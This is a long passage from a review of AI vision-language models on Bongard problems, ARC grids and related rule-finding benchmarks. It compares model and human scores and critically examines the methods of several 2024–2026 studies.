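The best scores for trained networks on the two earlier collections were 76% and 64%, against 91% for people. By late 2024, as the third row shows, general-purpose models with no training on either test placed both new images correctly in 96% to 99% of problems. The human and model scores are not quite comparable, because people judged one image at a time, while the models were given two images and the information that they belonged on opposite sides. Still, scores this high leave little room for people to outperform the models at sorting photographs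 by everyday rules such as "driving a car".

On Bongard-RWR, the best model found 5 of the 60 rules when shown the whole puzzle and 13 when working from its own descriptions. Every model did worse than chance at placing the two new images. The thirty people, mostly master's students, correctly stated an average of 39.2 rules. All the models and methods together solved 22 or 23 puzzles (Małkiński and colleagues give both figures), about as many as the lowest-scoring person.

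The participants rated the problems' difficulty at 7.6 out of 10 on average, and fewer than ten of them solved each of the ten hardest problems. But they solved 65%, a larger share than Wüst and colleagues' participants managed on the drawings. This makes it unlikely that the photographs were simply unreadable, though it doesn't prove that photographs make the rules easier for people, because the groups and puzzles differed.

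Małkiński and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with abstract rules rather than with drawings. Results on photographs support this conclusion, since models did well on one set and badly on another, and the main difference between the sets was the kind of rule. A model can often find the rule "driving a car" by naming the main object in each picture. When the rule is "one line" versus "two lines", the main object may be a road or a rope, and the model has to ignore what it is.

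In another experiment, they had each model describe the difference between the positive and negative example in each of six pairs, then find the rule from those descriptions. People often compare opposing pictures this way, but the models did worse than when they described each picture separately. On Bongard-RWR, the best score fell from 13 problems to 2. The models apparently gained nothing from the near-matching pairs that make many of Bongard's puzzles easier for people.

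The two teams' scores on the original drawings also differ. With the whole puzzle in one image, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 puzzles in Małkiński and colleagues' test and 31 in Wüst and colleagues'. GPT-4o solved 17 and 25, respectively. The teams used different instructions, drawings and judges, and perhaps different versions of Claude. A ten-puzzle difference between two models tested in separate studies is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

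### Coarse and fine rules in generated pictures

Sixty problems are too few to show which rules are hard, because most rules appear only once. Pawlonka and colleagues therefore made a larger version, Bongard-RWR+, with 5,400 problems based on 54 of the 60. A vision-language model described each original photograph, a language model rewrote the description in fifteen ways that kept the rule, and an image generator turned each version into a picture. Two annotators checked whether each picture showed the rule, and the team discarded about 30% of the pictures. A program then assembled ten varied sets of pictures for each side of a problem and paired every left-hand set with every right-hand one, producing 100 problems for each original.

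The problems provide less evidence than their number implies because they share 4,157 pictures and cover only 49 rules. A model that misunderstands one rule will fail about a hundred problems for the same reason. The annotators initially disagreed about 23% of the pictures, which suggests that some rules are hard to recognize in a realistic scene even for someone who knows them.

Pawlonka and colleagues distinguish coarse-grained rules, which a solver can find from the general content of the pictures, from fine-grained rules, which depend on details of outline or arrangement. Of the four open models in the main tests, InternVL2.5 was the best at choosing a rule. With 16 options, it was right about 75% of the time for rules about shape, size or branching, but less than half the time for rules about contours, rotation or angles.

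On some individual rules, InternVL2.5 scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It chose correctly 16% of the time for puzzle 76, which depends on whether the long sides of a figure curve inwards or outwards, and 22% of the time for puzzle 3, which contrasts outlined and filled figures. In Bongard's drawings, puzzle 3 is among the easiest. All eight models in Wüst and colleagues' study solved it, as did 19 of the 20 people.

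So the difficulty depends on the kind of picture as well as the rule. Małkiński and colleagues' conclusion needs a qualification, because the same rule can be coarse in one kind of picture and fine in another. An outlined square is obvious in a line drawing. In a realistic picture, the counterpart might be a wire frame or a hoop, and many other properties could draw the viewer's attention.

Variety among the pictures helped. InternVL2.5 chose the right rule from 16 options in 50% of problems when the program picked very similar pictures for one side, and in 62% when the pictures were most varied. If the examples of "vertical" are all trees, "nature" and "green" fit them as well, but few other rules fit a tree, a building and a standing person. Removing the colour left the scores about the same or improved them, as one would expect if colour mostly suggested false rules.

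Pawlonka and colleagues also trained small networks, including SNAIL, on as many as 51,840 problems of this kind, but they still sorted new images at chance. The networks received each picture as a feature vector from an encoder that had already learned from other images. This encoder is the most likely cause of the failure, since thousands of practice problems had been enough for high scores on Bongard-LOGO. Its weights stayed fixed, and a network can't learn to use details that the vectors don't preserve in a usable form.

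Newer models did better. In a smaller test, Pawlonka and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all proprietary models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, putting a single new image on the correct side 65% of the time, while the open models had all scored between 48% and 50%. It chose the right rule from 16 options 82% of the time, against 57% for InternVL2.5. The closest human comparison is with Małkiński and colleagues' participants, who scored 65%, but they had to state the rule, which is much harder than sorting images or choosing a rule from a list.

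### Which models these figures describe

Most of these scores are out of date. The eight models in Wüst and colleagues' study date from 2024, and the newest model with a published score on the hundred puzzles seems to be Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. It solved 44 of 99 by itself in a test by Langenfeld and colleagues, who counted an answer only if two human raters both accepted it. Their hybrid system, which combined the same model with written programs, solved 51. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the current flagship models on these puzzles.

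Results on related tests suggest that the old scores would poorly predict the results of such a test. In ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% in July 2026. Recent models can therefore do very well at finding an unstated rule from a few examples, at least when the examples are grids that can be written out exactly as text.

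The models' basic vision may have improved more slowly. BabyVision tests basic visual skills such as following a line through a tangle. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, while people scored close to 100%. Gemini 3 Pro scored well above both, but no model scored above 20.5% on counting stacked blocks. Those models date from late 2025, so these figures are also about a year old.

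A current flagship model would very probably solve more than 44 of Bongard's puzzles. The 41 spatial puzzles would be the most informative part of a new test, because o1 fell short mainly on those. The test would also need newly drawn puzzles alongside the originals, since each paper that discusses Bongard's solutions makes it more likely that later models have been trained on them.

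## 2025 to 2026: replacing the picture with words or symbols

A model that fails a Bongard problem may have misperceived the drawings, or perceived them well enough but missed the rule. Wüst and colleagues' extra tests didn't separate these possibilities cleanly, because o1 often stated the rule for drawings it couldn't sort. Another approach is to replace every picture in the problem with a description in words or code. If the same model then does much better, its vision was probably limiting it, and if it does no better, the problem is more likely its reasoning.

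How much such a result proves depends on how the pictures are described. In the puzzle that contrasts triangles with quadrilaterals, the word "triangle" would nearly give away the answer. A list of ten thousand pixel values would give away nothing, but few language models could make sense of it. The coordinates of the corners would give away part of the answer, but the solver would still have to notice that the number of corners matters. The same problem applies to RF4's 41 solutions in 1993, because people had typed in the shapes and sizes.

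### Bongard-LOGO as text

Bongard-LOGO comes with an exact description of every picture, namely the program that drew it. Vaishnav and Tammet (2026), in *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, gave these programs to twelve open models with between 8 and 32 billion weights. Each model received six positive and six negative programs and had to label a thirteenth. It answered 500 questions from each of the four test sets. This program, rewritten in a simpler notation, draws a triangle that has one side made of little squares:

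line(normal, 1, 0.5)

line(square, 1, 0.833)

line(normal, 1, 0.833)

The last number is again the turn, where 0.5 means straight ahead and 0.833 means 120 degrees to the left. Vaishnav and Tammet also tried a version that spelled out the commands in English, and one that added the rule itself to the programs. For comparison, they gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The table shows the percentage of queries labelled correctly, with the two abstract test sets averaged.

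| Input | Free-form | Basic shapes | Abstract shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.2 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| Programs, average of twelve models | 78.1 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| Programs in English, average | 79.3 | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| Programs and the rule, average | 79.3 | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| Programs, best model on each type | 96.2 | 76.4 | 66.3 |

Vaishnav and Tammet write that language models reach "mid–90s accuracy" on free-form problems. With the standard instructions, only one of the twelve models, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, scored that high. Ten of the others scored between 70% and 90%, and the smallest DeepSeek model scored 56%. With shorter instructions, Phi-4-Reasoning and its sister model Phi-4 both scored 97.0%. The table of those results also gives the two models identical scores on basic shapes, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

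Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that models are limited mainly by how they represent pictures, not by their ability to reason. But their main comparison is between one model's score on pictures and twelve other models' scores on programs. Gemini's 50% is also unusually low, since GPT-4o had scored 65% on Bongard-LOGO's drawings in Raghuraman and colleagues' test.

A fairer comparison would give the same models both kinds of input. The study comes closest to this with four open models that accept images. Their "visual baseline" averaged 62.6% on free-form problems, 57.1% on basic shapes and 57.5% on abstract ones. When they received all the programs plus a picture of the query, they averaged 62.4%, 55.3% and 58.2%, which is no improvement overall.

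Even with this comparison, the study doesn't establish how much any single model gains when programs replace pictures. The appendix doesn't make clear whether the baseline models saw all thirteen pictures or only the query. Adding the picture to the programs may also have lowered scores. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, scored 83.2% on free-form problems with the programs alone and 70.4% with the programs and the picture, though the instructions also differed.

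### Free-form problems as text comparison

Free-form problems are a poor test of reasoning once they are converted to text. One drawing program generates all the positive examples, and the text omits their random starting point, direction and size. The six positive programs should therefore be identical, while each negative one contains a changed command. A solver can label the query just by checking whether its text matches the positive examples. An ordinary text-comparison tool could do this almost perfectly without representing shape, so an average of 78% is not impressive.

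The models' errors fit this description. They correctly labelled 98.5% of the positive queries, in which the program matched the examples, but only 61.4% of the negative ones, in which a command had been changed.

Vaishnav and Tammet ran two controls to check that the models were using the structure of the programs. In one, they shuffled the commands of the query program. The average score on free-form problems fell to 58.0%, and Phi-4-Reasoning's score fell from 96.2% to 52.6%. This shows that the models didn't just count which commands occurred. But it doesn't show whether they understood the shape or compared the text, because shuffling also stops the text from matching. A shuffled positive program also usually draws a different shape, which no longer obeys the rule, but Vaishnav and Tammet still counted it as positive. So a perfect solver would call nearly every shuffled query negative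 and score about 50%.

In the other control, they divided the twelve examples at random between the positive and negative sides. This makes the labels useless, so a solver that relied on them should fall to 50% accuracy, because any random division is as likely as the same division with its sides swapped. A solver that goes only by which side the query fits better will give opposite answers to the two versions, and exactly one of those answers will be right.

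The models still averaged 70.6% on free-form problems, and Phi-4-Reasoning scored 86.8%. Suppose that for a share p of such pairs a solver is right both times, for a share q it is wrong both times, and for the rest it is right once. Its score is then p + (1 − p − q)/2, which means that

p − q = 2 × 0.868 − 1 = 0.736.

Phi-4-Reasoning must therefore have been right under both arrangements of the sides in roughly three-quarters of cases or more. It could do this because six of the twelve examples share the same program, however they are shuffled. A query is positive if it repeats that program and negative otherwise. Vaishnav and Tammet correctly suggest that the shuffled sides can still contain patterns that fit the query, but the pattern is probably just this repetition.

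### Abstract shapes

The abstract problems are a better test because their positive examples are different shapes that share a property such as convexity. Matching the text doesn't help much, and the models averaged only 61.0%. The best networks of 2020 had scored 63.9% and 65.4% on the same two test sets from the pixels alone, and Song and Yuan's later solver scored about 84%. Those networks had practised on thousands of problems, while the language models had practised on none. Still, exact descriptions weren't enough to make these models good at abstract rules.

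Giving the models the rule raised their average by a tenth of a point. Taken at face value, this means they had trouble applying the rules rather than finding them. However, the instructions that Vaishnav and Tammet print for the version without the rule also contain the line stating it. This is probably a slip in the appendix, but if the models received that line in both versions, the comparison is meaningless.

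Applying a rule to a program is also hard. A person looking at a picture of a shape with a dent can tell at once that it isn't convex, but with only the program, they must follow the path stroke by stroke and check whether every turn goes the same way. Most people would probably draw the shape to do this. A model given the program doesn't have to interpret an image, but it has to work out the shape from a list of numbers, and the instructions printed for this version include no explanation of what the numbers mean.

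The English descriptions have a more serious fault. The triangle program above works only if the turtle makes each turn before it draws the stroke. The English version puts each turn after the stroke: draw one unit, continue straight, draw one unit, turn left by 120 degrees, draw one unit. These instructions produce a line two units long with a one-unit arm attached, and the pen stops about 1.7 units from where it started. Yet the paper uses this example to illustrate the concept "closed shape". The longer example in the appendix has the same fault.

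Wrong geometry doesn't affect a solver that only compares texts, because every description contains the same mistake, but it does affect one that tries to work out what the shape looks like. This may be why the English version did slightly better than the programs on free-form and basic shapes but slightly worse on abstract ones. The low scores on abstract shapes and the high scores on free-form shapes are therefore both weak evidence of how well the solver reasons.

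### Descriptions of photographs

Photographs don't come with programs, so someone or something has to write the descriptions. In an earlier study, Vaishnav and Tammet (2025), in *A Cognitive Paradigm Approach to Probe the Perception-Reasoning Interface in VLMs*, had models write their own. They compared three procedures on 500 questions from Bongard-OpenWorld and 400 from Bongard-HOI:

- The model received all thirteen pictures at once and labelled the query.
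- The model received the twelve examples and summed up the rule in at most twenty words. It then labelled the query using only that summary and the query picture.
- The model described each picture separately, without information about the puzzle. It then received the thirteen descriptions, found a rule and labelled the query from the text alone.

The human scores in the table come from the teams that made the two collections.

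| Procedure | OpenWorld, GPT-4o | OpenWorld, Gemini 2.0 | HOI, GPT-4o | HOI, Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures at once | 80.0% | 82.2% | 68.5% | 50.8% |
| Rule first, then the query | 88.0% | 86.8% | 71.8% | 61.3% |
| Separate descriptions | 92.8% | 93.6% | 77.3% | 74.5% |
| People | 91.0% | 91.0% | 91.4% | 91.4% |

Descriptions brought both models up to the human level on Bongard-OpenWorld. The models scored two or three points higher than people, but this difference could be due to chance, and the people had answered a different selection of questions. Descriptions also helped on Bongard-HOI, but people still led by 14 points or more.

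Each model wrote its own descriptions from the same pictures, so it must have been able to perceive what the descriptions contained. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that the models couldn't see the pictures properly. When using descriptions, each model dealt with one picture at a time and put the details into words before comparing them. Splitting the task into two steps, with the pictures still in place, had already given GPT-4o eight of its thirteen extra points on Bongard-OpenWorld.

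The gain also came entirely from the negative queries. Given all the pictures at once, GPT-4o labelled 93.6% of the positive queries and 66.4% of the negative ones correctly. Given descriptions, it labelled 92.8% of each correctly. GPT-4o seems to have accepted many of the negative pictures because those in this collection nearly fit the rule, and to have applied the rule more strictly when it worked from written descriptions.

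This tendency may also help explain why every score in the table is far below that of Małkiński and colleagues' best model, which placed both new images correctly in 99% of Bongard-HOI problems. In their test, one of the two images always belonged on each side, so the models only had to decide which fitted the rule better. A model that accepts near misses can pass that test and still fail when it has to judge a single image.

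### When one model describes and another reasons

Poor vision better explains the weaker models' scores. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, an open model from Meta, scored 55.1% on Bongard-OpenWorld with its own descriptions. When Vaishnav and Tammet gave it GPT-4o's descriptions of the same photographs, it scored 91.0%. The smaller 11B version rose from 53.4% to 84.2%. Phi-4, which can't process images, scored 92.0% with GPT-4o's descriptions.

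This experiment is much cleaner than the one with drawing programs, because the reasoning model stays the same and only the source of the descriptions changes. These models could find and apply everyday rules once they had good descriptions, so their own descriptions must have left out or distorted something important.

The descriptions may also have made the rules easier to find. The instructions were to describe the objects in the picture, their colour and material, any activities, the weather and the mood, and to give a summary. Rules such as "animals are running" draw on these categories. Much of the work in finding a rule is selecting the relevant details, and these descriptions already leave out most of what a photograph contains and keep what people usually care about.

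Another of Vaishnav and Tammet's tests shows that finding the rule was only part of the difficulty. They gave several open models a rule that GPT-4o had written, together with the query picture. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B correctly accepted 98.4% of the positive queries but rejected only 38.0% of the negative ones. Evidently it either didn't check the picture closely against the rule or tended to answer yes regardless of the picture. Pixtral-12B, an open model from the French company Mistral, correctly accepted 89.2% of the positive queries and rejected 86.8% of the negative ones.

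Linhares and, for photographs, Wu and colleagues had argued that a good description of a picture depends on the rest of the puzzle. But GPT-4o wrote its descriptions without seeing the rest of the puzzle, and they were enough for scores above 90%. For rules about everyday things, a long enough description written in advance seems to work.

Replacing the picture with words works less well for geometry. Vaishnav and Tammet warn that their procedure may not suit rules about shape that are hard to put into words. In their 2026 paper they add that it does poorly on Bongard-LOGO, which is why they turned to the drawing programs. Linhares's example of the blobs that nobody could describe over the telephone is still a valid objection.

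### ARC and its grids

A description is much less likely to leave something out or give something away if the pictures are small grids of coloured squares. The AI researcher François Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) from such grids. Each task gives a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output. It must then produce the output for a new input, with every square correct.

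In one simple kind of task, the inputs show green outlines on a black background. The outputs are the same except that yellow fills any area that an outline completely encloses. The table shows a small input-output pair as a language model might receive it, with 0 for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0 | 0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0 |
| 0 3 0 3 0 3 0 0 0 | 0 3 4 3 0 3 0 0 0 |
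| 0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0 | 0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0 |

ARC has no negative examples, but its example pairs still rule out wrong rules. "Put a yellow square in the middle of every green shape" fails here because the shape on the right has a gap and stays empty. That shape serves the same purpose as a near miss in a Bongard problem. A solver has almost no chance of guessing the output, since 27 squares with ten possible colours allow 10^27 outputs. It therefore needs a rule that gives the same output as the intended one, at least on that input.

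Converting a grid into numbers loses no information and requires no judgement about what matters. But squares that touch vertically in the picture end up a full row's length apart in the text, so a vertical line is harder to recognise than a horizontal one. The digits also introduce an order that the colours don't have.

### ARC scores from 2025 to 2026

The organisation ARC Prize maintains the tests and runs a yearly contest. It calls the original version ARC-AGI-1 and the harder second version ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize reports that the best program in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and that the best commercial model in December of that year, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that scores then rose very quickly.

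| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Small systems improved too. Programs in the contest run on limited hardware without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and that three other teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry, built on an open model, that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors and twelve hours of computing time. Its agents wrote and tested programs to transform the grids.

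*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, says that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private test and between them solved every task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post that questions these baselines, notes that nothing else is known about the two and that they were presumably not typical. It also cites an independent study of 1,729 people recruited online, who averaged 76% on the public training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks.

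For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* states that at least two members of the public solved every task. That doesn't mean that an average person would get 100%, because the organisers kept only tasks that met this standard. Suppose that ten people try a task and each has an even chance of solving it. The probability that at least two succeed is

1 − (1 + 10)/2^10 = 98.9%.

A test made up entirely of such tasks would easily meet the standard, even though the average person would score 50% on it. The 100% figure describes what groups can do. GPT-6.2 scores slightly below 100% on ARC-AGI-2. On the first version of ARC-AGI, it does about as well as the two selected testers and far better than the average online participant, although they worked on different sets of tasks.

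These scores show that current models can find an unstated rule from a few examples, and apply it exactly, when they get the examples as text. An inability to work out abstract rules therefore can't be a general explanation for failures on Bongard problems. It might still partly explain the failures of models from 2024, which were much worse at tasks of this kind.

Knowing the format surely helps the models too. ARC has been public for years, and developers have had good reason to train their models on similar tasks. The test tasks are new to the models, but the general style isn't. An average online participant may never have seen a task in this style.

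A third version, ARC-AGI-3, tests learning in interactive games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning.

### The same grids as text and as images

ARC's scores don't show how well models would do if they were given the grids as images. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of Hofstadter's, has studied this with her group at the Santa Fe Institute. In 2023 they published ConceptARC, which has 160 tasks in ARC's format, ten for each of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, same and different, or horizontal and vertical. Many of these concepts also appear in Bongard's puzzles. Grouping the tasks by concept lets researchers check whether a solver that succeeds on one task about "inside" also succeeds on the others.

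In that year's tests, people solved 91% of the items and GPT-4 solved 33% of them from text. The group also gave the simplest tasks to GPT-4 as text and to GPT-4V, its version for images, as pictures. GPT-4 solved about two-thirds of them and GPT-4V about a quarter, while people solved 95%. These scores are outdated, but the difference between text and pictures is still informative because the rules were the same and the text gave no hints about them.

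Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with newer models, including OpenAI's o3, which reason at length before they answer. This time they asked for the rule in words as well as the output grid, and judged whether each rule expressed the concept the task's designers intended. Some models produced as many correct grids as people did when the tasks were given as text, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply when the tasks were given as images.

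The written rules complicate both results. When the models worked from text, their correct grids often came with a rule that relied on a superficial feature of the examples. People's rules captured the intended concept much more often. For instance, a solver given colours as numbers might notice that the object to keep always has the highest number. A person looking at the coloured grid would have no reason to think of that, since green isn't "higher" than red.

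With images, many of the models' rules expressed the right concept even though the output grid was wrong. A rule might correctly call for filling the enclosed areas, for example, while the output grid was the wrong size or had a square in the wrong place. This resembles o1's performance on Bongard's puzzles. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone probably overestimates models' abstract reasoning with text and underestimates it with images.

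It is debatable whether an unintended rule should count against a solver. Such a rule is acceptable in a Bongard problem if it separates the two sides, and could be acceptable in a grid task if it also works on new inputs. A rule about the highest number might work on new inputs by luck, then fail when someone changes the colours. The rule a model writes down may also not be the one that produced its grid, and people's explanations of their answers have the same weakness.

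The drop in performance from text to images is stronger evidence than the Bongard-LOGO experiment about whether models struggle with seeing or reasoning, because researchers presented the same tasks in both formats and neither format revealed the rule. Image input clearly made the tasks harder for the models of 2023 and 2025. The rules these models wrote when given text suggest that better vision alone wouldn't have made them reason as people do. ARC's more recent scores come from text, so they don't show how much of the gap between text and images remains in the latest models.

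## 2026: rules written as programs, and networks trained to find them

Anyone who describes a picture in words has to choose which details to include before knowing which ones matter. A program can instead go back to the picture and measure whatever a proposed rule mentions. Depeweg and colleagues' system did this with a fixed vocabulary. In February 2026, Langenfeld and colleagues had a vision-language model write new Python code for every rule it proposed.

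### Writing and tuning a program for each rule

The solver uses one model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, both to propose rules and to check them. The model proposes twelve rules per puzzle. For six of them, it gets the solutions to the three preceding puzzles as examples, because Bongard's ideas build on one another. For the other six, it gets the solutions to three randomly chosen puzzles, which adds variety.

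The model then writes five programs for each rule, each of which labels a drawing as positive or negative. In puzzle 11, for example, the rule is elongated against compact figures. A program can find a figure's outline and compute its circularity, commonly defined as

4π × area / perimeter².

This measure is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.50 for a rectangle four times as long as it is wide. Low values therefore suggest an elongated figure, but the exact cut-off is hard to guess, so the model gives only a range of plausible values for it.

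A standard search method called Bayesian optimization then looks for a good cut-off. In each of 15 steps, it tries a value, counts how many example drawings the program sorts correctly, and uses the results so far to choose the next value. Suppose the compact figures all have a circularity above 0.72 and the elongated ones are all below 0.55. Any cut-off in between works, and even 15 random tries between 0 and 1 would land in that gap at least once about 94% of the time.

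The solver tunes each program on five positive and five negative examples and holds out the remaining pair. If a program still makes mistakes, the model revises it once. The best programs then vote on the held-out pair, provided they sort at least nine of the ten drawings correctly. If none do, the model labels the pair itself by reasoning in words. The solver gives the most accurate rule as its answer.

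The extra pair is a useful check because adjustable cut-offs can fit by accident, as they did for the decision tree in puzzle 71. A measurement unrelated to the rule has about a 4% chance of sorting at least nine of the ten drawings correctly at some cut-off. With twelve such measurements, the chance that at least one will do this is about 38%.

### What the programs added

Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone solved 44 of the 99 puzzles numbered 2 to 100, and the full system solved 51. GPT-4o solved 24 alone and 31 with the full system, though the published marks for its individual answers add up to 25 for the model alone. The average person in Wüst and colleagues' study solved 47.

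The full system solved seven more puzzles than Claude alone. It solved 13 that Claude alone had failed, including puzzle 11, and failed six that Claude alone had solved, including the triangles and quadrilaterals of puzzle 6. If each of these 19 puzzles was equally likely to go either way, the system would come out at least this far ahead about 8% of the time. GPT-4o also came out ahead, gaining 13 puzzles and losing seven, so luck is less likely to explain both improvements.

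It is less clear that the code was responsible. Each model working alone proposed one rule and was given no solutions to other puzzles, whereas the full system proposed twelve rules and was given such solutions. Langenfeld and colleagues didn't test a version that chose among the twelve rules without programs. For at least one puzzle, the examples contained the answer, because puzzles 36 and 37 share the rule "triangle above circle" and the solution to 36 was among the examples for 37. The full system solved both puzzles, which Claude alone had failed.

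The solver also had help writing code. Its designers had written or corrected programs for 59 of Bongard's puzzles, and they gave the model the one whose rule was most similar to the rule it was checking. The designers don't mention excluding the program for the puzzle being solved. If it was included, a correct rule would have been easier to turn into working code than a wrong one.

The comparison with people is also imprecise because their answers were marked by a different standard. Two human raters marked the system's answers and accepted any rule that worked, even if Bongard had intended a different one. For example, they accepted GPT-4o's answer "not a quadrilateral" for puzzle 10, which contrasts triangles with quadrilaterals. The AI judge that marked the human participants' answers had instructions to reject answers of that kind. Given these differences, a lead of four puzzles over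 the average person is too small to show that the system did better.

Rules written as code and rules written in words are easier to compare on a simpler task. The model was given the correct rule and ten labelled drawings, and had to label the remaining pair. The table shows Claude's accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 50%.

| Kind of rule | Words | Programs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 90.4 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
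| Number | 87.8 | 75.6 | 83.3 |
| Same or different | 84.5 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Size | 97.2 | 93.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial | 74.4 | 79.2 | 81.5 |
| All | 83.5 | 82.1 | 86.5 |

Rules written as programs did better on sameness and position, which are easy to express as measurements, while rules written in words did better on named concepts and, more surprisingly, on number. Counting is easy for a program, but in Bongard's puzzles it must first find the things to count, which may be lines, ovals or groups of ovals.

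GPT-4o scored 72.7% overall with rules written as programs and 77.5% with rules written in words, so the benefit of code depends on how well the model writes it. The published category scores match GPT-4o's overall scores only if two rows of the table are swapped. With those rows swapped, its programs also scored higher than its rules in words on sameness (81.0% to 70.2%), but not on position.

Checking can't help if none of the proposed rules is right. The model never proposed the correct rule for puzzle 75, which has a triangle and an arc, although it could handle dents in puzzle 4 and triangles in puzzles 6 and 10. Among Foundalis's students, 26 of 30 had solved puzzle 75. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, so these results show only what the method added to models of that time. Newer models might propose better rules and write better code.

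### Did the models remember Bongard's solutions?

To check for memorized answers, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the positive and negative drawings in each puzzle and changed the rule in the instructions to match. Claude's accuracy at labelling the remaining pair went from 83.5% to 83.8%, and GPT-4o's from 77.5% to 77.1%.

A model that had memorized which drawings count as positive would have done worse after the swap, so such memory probably didn't matter much. But the models got the rule in both versions. A model that knew all of Bongard's published solutions could pass the check easily, so the check doesn't show whether Claude remembered any of the 44 rules it stated by itself. Claude probably didn't remember every solution, since it failed puzzles 36 and 37.

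### Programs built from a model's own judgements

A short program can measure how elongated a figure is but can't recognize a birthday cake. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, Wüst and colleagues have the program call a vision-language model to recognize such things. The model first gets all the example pictures and lists up to ten objects, ten properties and ten actions that might matter. It then gets the pictures one at a time and identifies which listed items are present in each. A search program combines these results into a rule without processing the pictures itself.

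In one problem, the positive examples show birthday cakes with candles. A model that had to state the rule directly answered "candles", which also fitted one of the negative examples. The search found

exists(birthday cake) and exists(candles),

rewritten here in a simpler notation. The language also has "or", "not" and, for some collections, counting and comparison.

The search prefers the rules that sort the most examples correctly. It breaks ties by using a weight for each item,

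(p / P) × p / (p + n),

where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples that contain the item, and P is the total number of positive examples. An object in all six positive examples and one negative example gets 6/6 × 6/7 = 0.86, while an object in three of each gets 3/6 × 3/6 = 0.25. The search lasts ten seconds. Longer searches tended to find rules that fitted the examples but worked less well on new pictures, as one would expect when many accidental rules are available.

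The researchers tested five open models on five collections. Three were the Bongard-style collections of photographs described earlier. The fourth, COCOLogic, uses everyday photographs with logical rules, such as "a dog or a car, but not both". The fifth, CLEVR-Hans3, has computer-generated scenes of simple solids and rules such as "a small metal cube and a small metal sphere". In these last two, the solver got 20 examples instead of 12. The table shows the percentage of new images sorted correctly, averaged over the five models.

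| Collection | Problems | Model alone | With programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-HOI | 166 | 64.3 | 72.9 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | 200 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| Bongard-RWR | 60 | 50.1 | 53.3 |
| COCOLogic | 10 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 3 | 48.5 | 75.2 |

Each model's average over the collections rose by 5.5 to 13.5 points. But nearly two-thirds of the overall gain came from the three problems in CLEVR-Hans3, and without them the average gain was about four points. On Bongard-RWR, which uses Bongard's own rules, the models still scored close to chance.

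The improvement seems to have come from the search. When the researchers gave the models the same reports as text and asked them to find the rule, the average score stayed the same for one model and fell for the other four. Vaishnav and Tammet had found large gains from text, but their descriptions were much fuller, and GPT-4o had written the ones that helped the weaker models most.

On CLEVR-Hans3, the method did about as well as long reasoning while generating less than a tenth as much text. GPT-5 scored 65.0% when it reasoned at length, and a version without such reasoning scored 68.3% with programs. The difference is two pictures out of 60, which is too small to mean much.

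The language has no terms for spatial relations, which were also the hardest rules for o1. A small model, InternVL3-8B, therefore couldn't find "triangle above circle" in Bongard's puzzles 36 and 37, with or without programs. According to the supplement to *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, the researchers then gave GPT-5 ten drawings from puzzle 36 and asked for five new functions. These included "above", "below" and "left of", and with them the search solved both puzzles. This suggests a model can supply missing vocabulary, as people did for Depeweg's system, but two puzzles with the same rule are thin evidence.

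### People and programs in the same game

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) adapts this method to a game in which the solver chooses its own examples, and compares the method with people. Each game starts with one scene of coloured blocks that obeys a hidden rule and one that breaks it. The player builds a new scene, predicts whether it obeys the rule, and then learns the answer. After a correct prediction, the player may guess the rule, and gets a counterexample if the guess is wrong. The player has at most 30 scenes to find the rule.

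Nineteen people won 73.3% of their games, though they played only six of the 28 games and their results varied widely. The best player using Wüst and colleagues' method won 35.7% of all 28 games, as did the best player using a vision-language model without programs. When the players using the method got exact descriptions instead of images, the best won 56.4%, so poor perception caused much of their difficulty, but not all of it. Another program-based player won 92.1% of its games from images, but the researchers had given it the game's own rule language and a vision model trained on the game's scenes.

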